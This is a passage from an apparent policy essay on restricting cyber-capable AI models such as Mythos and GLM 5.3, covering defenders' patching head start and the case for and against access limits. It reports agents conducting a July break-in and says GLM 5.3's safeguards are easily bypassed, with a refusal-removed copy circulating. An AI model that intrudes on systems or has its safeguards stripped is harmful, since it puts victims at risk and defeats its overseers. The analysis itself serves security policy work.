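GLM 5.3 also caught up faster than the trend would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend on security benchmarks. If open-weight models had stayed 8 months behind that trend, they would have needed about 15 months to match Mythos. But GLM 5.3 matched it at building exploits in less than five months. One likely reason is that Z.ai trained the model specifically on finding vulnerabilities, so it may be further behind on other skills. In AISI's longest simulated attack, which has 32 steps, the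 older GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

Z.ai built safeguards into GLM 5.3, but they are easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues did so between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their filters on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM 5.3's safeguards entirely costs about $1,200. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out in late August, and jyn (2026) reports in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that an outside group had released a copy with its refusals removed by September 4. The hardware to run the model at home costs perhaps $5,000 to $15,000.

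### What can people fix in that time?

Suppose a fix takes 100 days, close to the Zero Day Initiative's median, and half of the machines have it 27 days later with silent updates or 41 days later with manual ones. The table gives the last day someone could report a flaw and still have half of the machines patched before the open-weight model is released, counting from the day defenders get the restricted model.

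| Goal when the open-weight model arrives | Delay of 143 days | Delay of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | Day 43 | Day 143 |
| Half of machines have it, with silent updates | Day 16 | Day 116 |
| Half of machines have it, with manual updates | Day 2 | Day 102 |

With the delay seen for GLM 5.3, defenders had about two weeks to find and report flaws soon enough to protect most users. An 8-month delay would have given them nearly four months. These figures are rough, because half of all fixes take longer than the median, but they show that a few extra months of delay can multiply the useful part of the head start.

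Speeding up repairs has a similar effect, and defenders have more control over it. Chrome took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system. If a repair takes 20 days, the fix for a flaw reported as late as day 96 could reach half of the machines before the open-weight model arrived. The head start therefore helps most when the partner owns the software and updates it automatically, and least when volunteers have to fix it. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, so for most of those flaws the head start ended before there was a fix.

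A developer can't extend the head start, because it ends when a competitor releases a comparable model. Releasing a new restricted model creates another head start for the flaws it finds, but the backlog from the previous head start remains.

### The case for limits

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the April restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Both arguments hold even if the limits eventually fail, as long as people use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

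The other argument is that limits deter casual misusers. A skilled group can do without any particular model, but inexperienced people may give up when a filter blocks their request or an application requires a passport. Fasano and colleagues' tests support part of this argument because simple tricks that defeated GLM 5.3 failed against Claude, but the tests don't show what users do after being refused. Since late August, those users have been able to download GLM 5.3 instead, so the deterrent has probably weakened.

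In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the restricted model was never the main danger. In Saxe's view, most cybercrime isn't limited by any single hard task, such as finding new flaws. Criminals would gain more from a private agent that helps with many ordinary steps, and an open-weight model already provides one that no developer can monitor. This fits the attacks that agencies have reported since September, which mostly exploit known weaknesses. Saxe's argument is that limits on closed models miss much of the risk, not that they do harm.

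### The case against

The most practical objection to limits is that they keep out defenders. After the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on US models blocked its requests, according to Axios. A company investigating a real attack can't wait weeks for approval. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, which covers incident response, partly answers this objection, but Defense Access works much better for a company that applies before it needs help.

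Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's published criteria make its choices more predictable, but it can still narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing an extreme concentration of power. The same article contrasts Amodei's caution with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the US to develop more open models, though each man's company would profit if his view prevailed.

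Z.ai argues that defenses should be open because everyone's software is vulnerable to attack. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it acknowledges that it can't control what people do with the weights, so it can't limit the benefits to defenders.

Lbath and colleagues object that the evidence for access controls is weak, as they graded it, and they found no measured effect on misuse. Nobody has a good measurement, so the controls may still work. The effect would be hard to measure because few incident reports name the model an attacker used, and a drop in attacks with Claude could mean that attackers had switched to GLM.

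The lack of visible harm from open-weight models is just as hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert took this as weakening the case for a ban. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later that month, and on October 30 Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the risks began to materialize. Attackers seldom reveal their tools, so a month without a known attack is weak evidence of safety. The disclosures are weak evidence against open weights because a closed model or a person could have found the same flaws.

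A short restriction on a model that is clearly ahead of others seems worthwhile, because the drawbacks are temporary and some pipeline owners can fix many vulnerabilities in a few months. The case weakens once a comparable open-weight model is released, because the restriction then denies blocked defenders a capability that attackers can download. Filters on closed models may still stop some careless or lazy attackers, but developers then have more reason to approve defenders quickly.

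### A small project's options

Access limits would hardly matter to two volunteers who maintain the open-source library that turns the online shop's invoices into PDFs and want a strong model to check every pull request. Anthropic lets any user of its generally available models review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source and patch known issues. Claude Opus 5.5, one of those models, did about as well as the open model GLM 5.3 in SecPRBench, so good recall required neither a restricted model nor an open one.

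The limits matter more when the harness is used to prove a finding, because Anthropic's filters may interrupt that step. A poorly designed harness could record the interruption as a clean result. The volunteers should set the harness to mark any refused request as an unfinished check, and have a person review the finding.

If refusals are frequent, each volunteer can apply for Defense Access using a paid plan and a government ID. Individual access covers only the person who applied. From December 15, 2026, the tier also stops accepting API keys, which many pipelines use to connect to a model. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. This takes more work to set up, but the pipeline no longer has to store a long-lived secret that an agent could leak.

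The volunteers probably can't run Mythos 5 scans themselves, since Claude Security offers those only on the Enterprise plan. They could sign up for free scans from Anthropic or Z.ai. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits, but these go to organizations that help maintainers, and TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers." Two people with a few free hours a week may already have more findings than they can handle.

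An open-weight model is useful to the volunteers mainly as a backup. GLM 5.3 cost far more per change than Opus 5.5 in SecPRBench, but no company or government can withdraw a copy they have downloaded. The June pause cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at short notice, and the order behind it targeted people who aren't US citizens, including many maintainers. A harness that can switch models with one setting would let the volunteers keep checking pull requests through the next pause.
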